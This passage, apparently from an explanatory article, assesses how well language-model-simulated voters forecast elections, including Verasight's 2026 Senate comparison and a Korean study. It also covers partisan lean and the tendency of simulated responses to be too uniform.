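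The simulation put Democrats ahead by 18.7 points nationally, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Democrats were on track to win by about 14 points when Morris reviewed the polls, so the simulation was about 5 points too high and the polls about 5 points too low. Jonaitis and colleagues list leftward bias among the method's persistent problems, and a simulation that leans left will look good in a year when the polls underestimate Democrats. This result alone therefore can't show that the simulated biographies and memories helped.

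Simulations of legislative elections face a further difficulty because the candidates differ by district. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) tested simulated voters on South Korean elections. The simulated voters picked the winner in all three presidential elections but in neither of the two parliamentary elections, where they had to choose between party labels instead of named local candidates. The average error in vote shares was still smaller in the parliamentary elections, at 4.9 points compared with 7.5 in the presidential ones.

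Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* allows a closer comparison with polls. It covers 14 Senate races, with 1,000 voters in each state simulated by OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Verasight fixed the forecasts five weeks before the election, when the language model could not have had access to the results, but reported them afterwards. They therefore fall somewhere between a live forecast and a back-test.

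| | Simulated voters | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error on the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Right winners | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this outcome, and Morris co-wrote the report. Much of the gap came from overall lean. Subtracting each method's average lean reduces the typical error to about 6.0 points for the simulated voters and 5.1 for the polls.

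The lean toward Republicans is the opposite of what Jonaitis and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Verasight matched its simulated voters to the 2024 result, although it also used 2026 data on party identification. A simulated electorate matched to the last result tends to underestimate a swing away from it, as PoSSUM did in 2024.

### Bias and too little variety

The political lean changes with the language model and the prompt, so a forecaster can't correct for it by subtracting a constant. In a separate test in Georgia, Zhou and colleagues gave six language models several versions of the campaign information. When the information presented Trump's policies more favourably than Harris's, the September version of Qwen-Max still had Harris ahead by 8 points, while the April version had Trump ahead by 24.

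Simulated people also tend to be too similar. Zhang and colleagues found that simulated answers to ANES questions were more concentrated on a few options than the real survey answers were. Verasight cites a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues that found something similar. That study also found that the same prompt gave different results over three months.

In the Senate test, Verasight compared its simulated voters with a large poll of real ones. The simulation usually got the direction of differences between groups right, with a correlation of 0.79, but understated their size. The errors were largest among young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. A language model can predict a committed Republican's vote from the party label alone, but these groups have weaker ties to a party. They can also decide a close election.

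If a simulation understates the differences between groups of voters, its statewide error tends to be smaller in an evenly divided state than in a one-sided one. Suppose two groups vote 60% and 40% Democratic, but a simulation gives 55% and 45%. If the groups are the same size, the true and simulated Democratic shares of the state are both 50%. If the first group makes up 90% of the state, the true share is 58% and the simulated share is 54%. PoSSUM's errors followed this pattern and were largest in safe states, although Cerina attributes this to the statistical model rather than to the language model.

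Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes the company's earlier attempts to reproduce survey answers. The first three gave largely discouraging results, and for the fourth, the company built the strongest version it could.

In FlockVote, as on the Fudan platform, the simulated voters don't interact. Zhou and colleagues propose letting them do so next, which would add the opinion dynamics that these simulations lack. It could also make the biases worse, because if the language model makes some voters too favourable to one party, those voters would persuade others.
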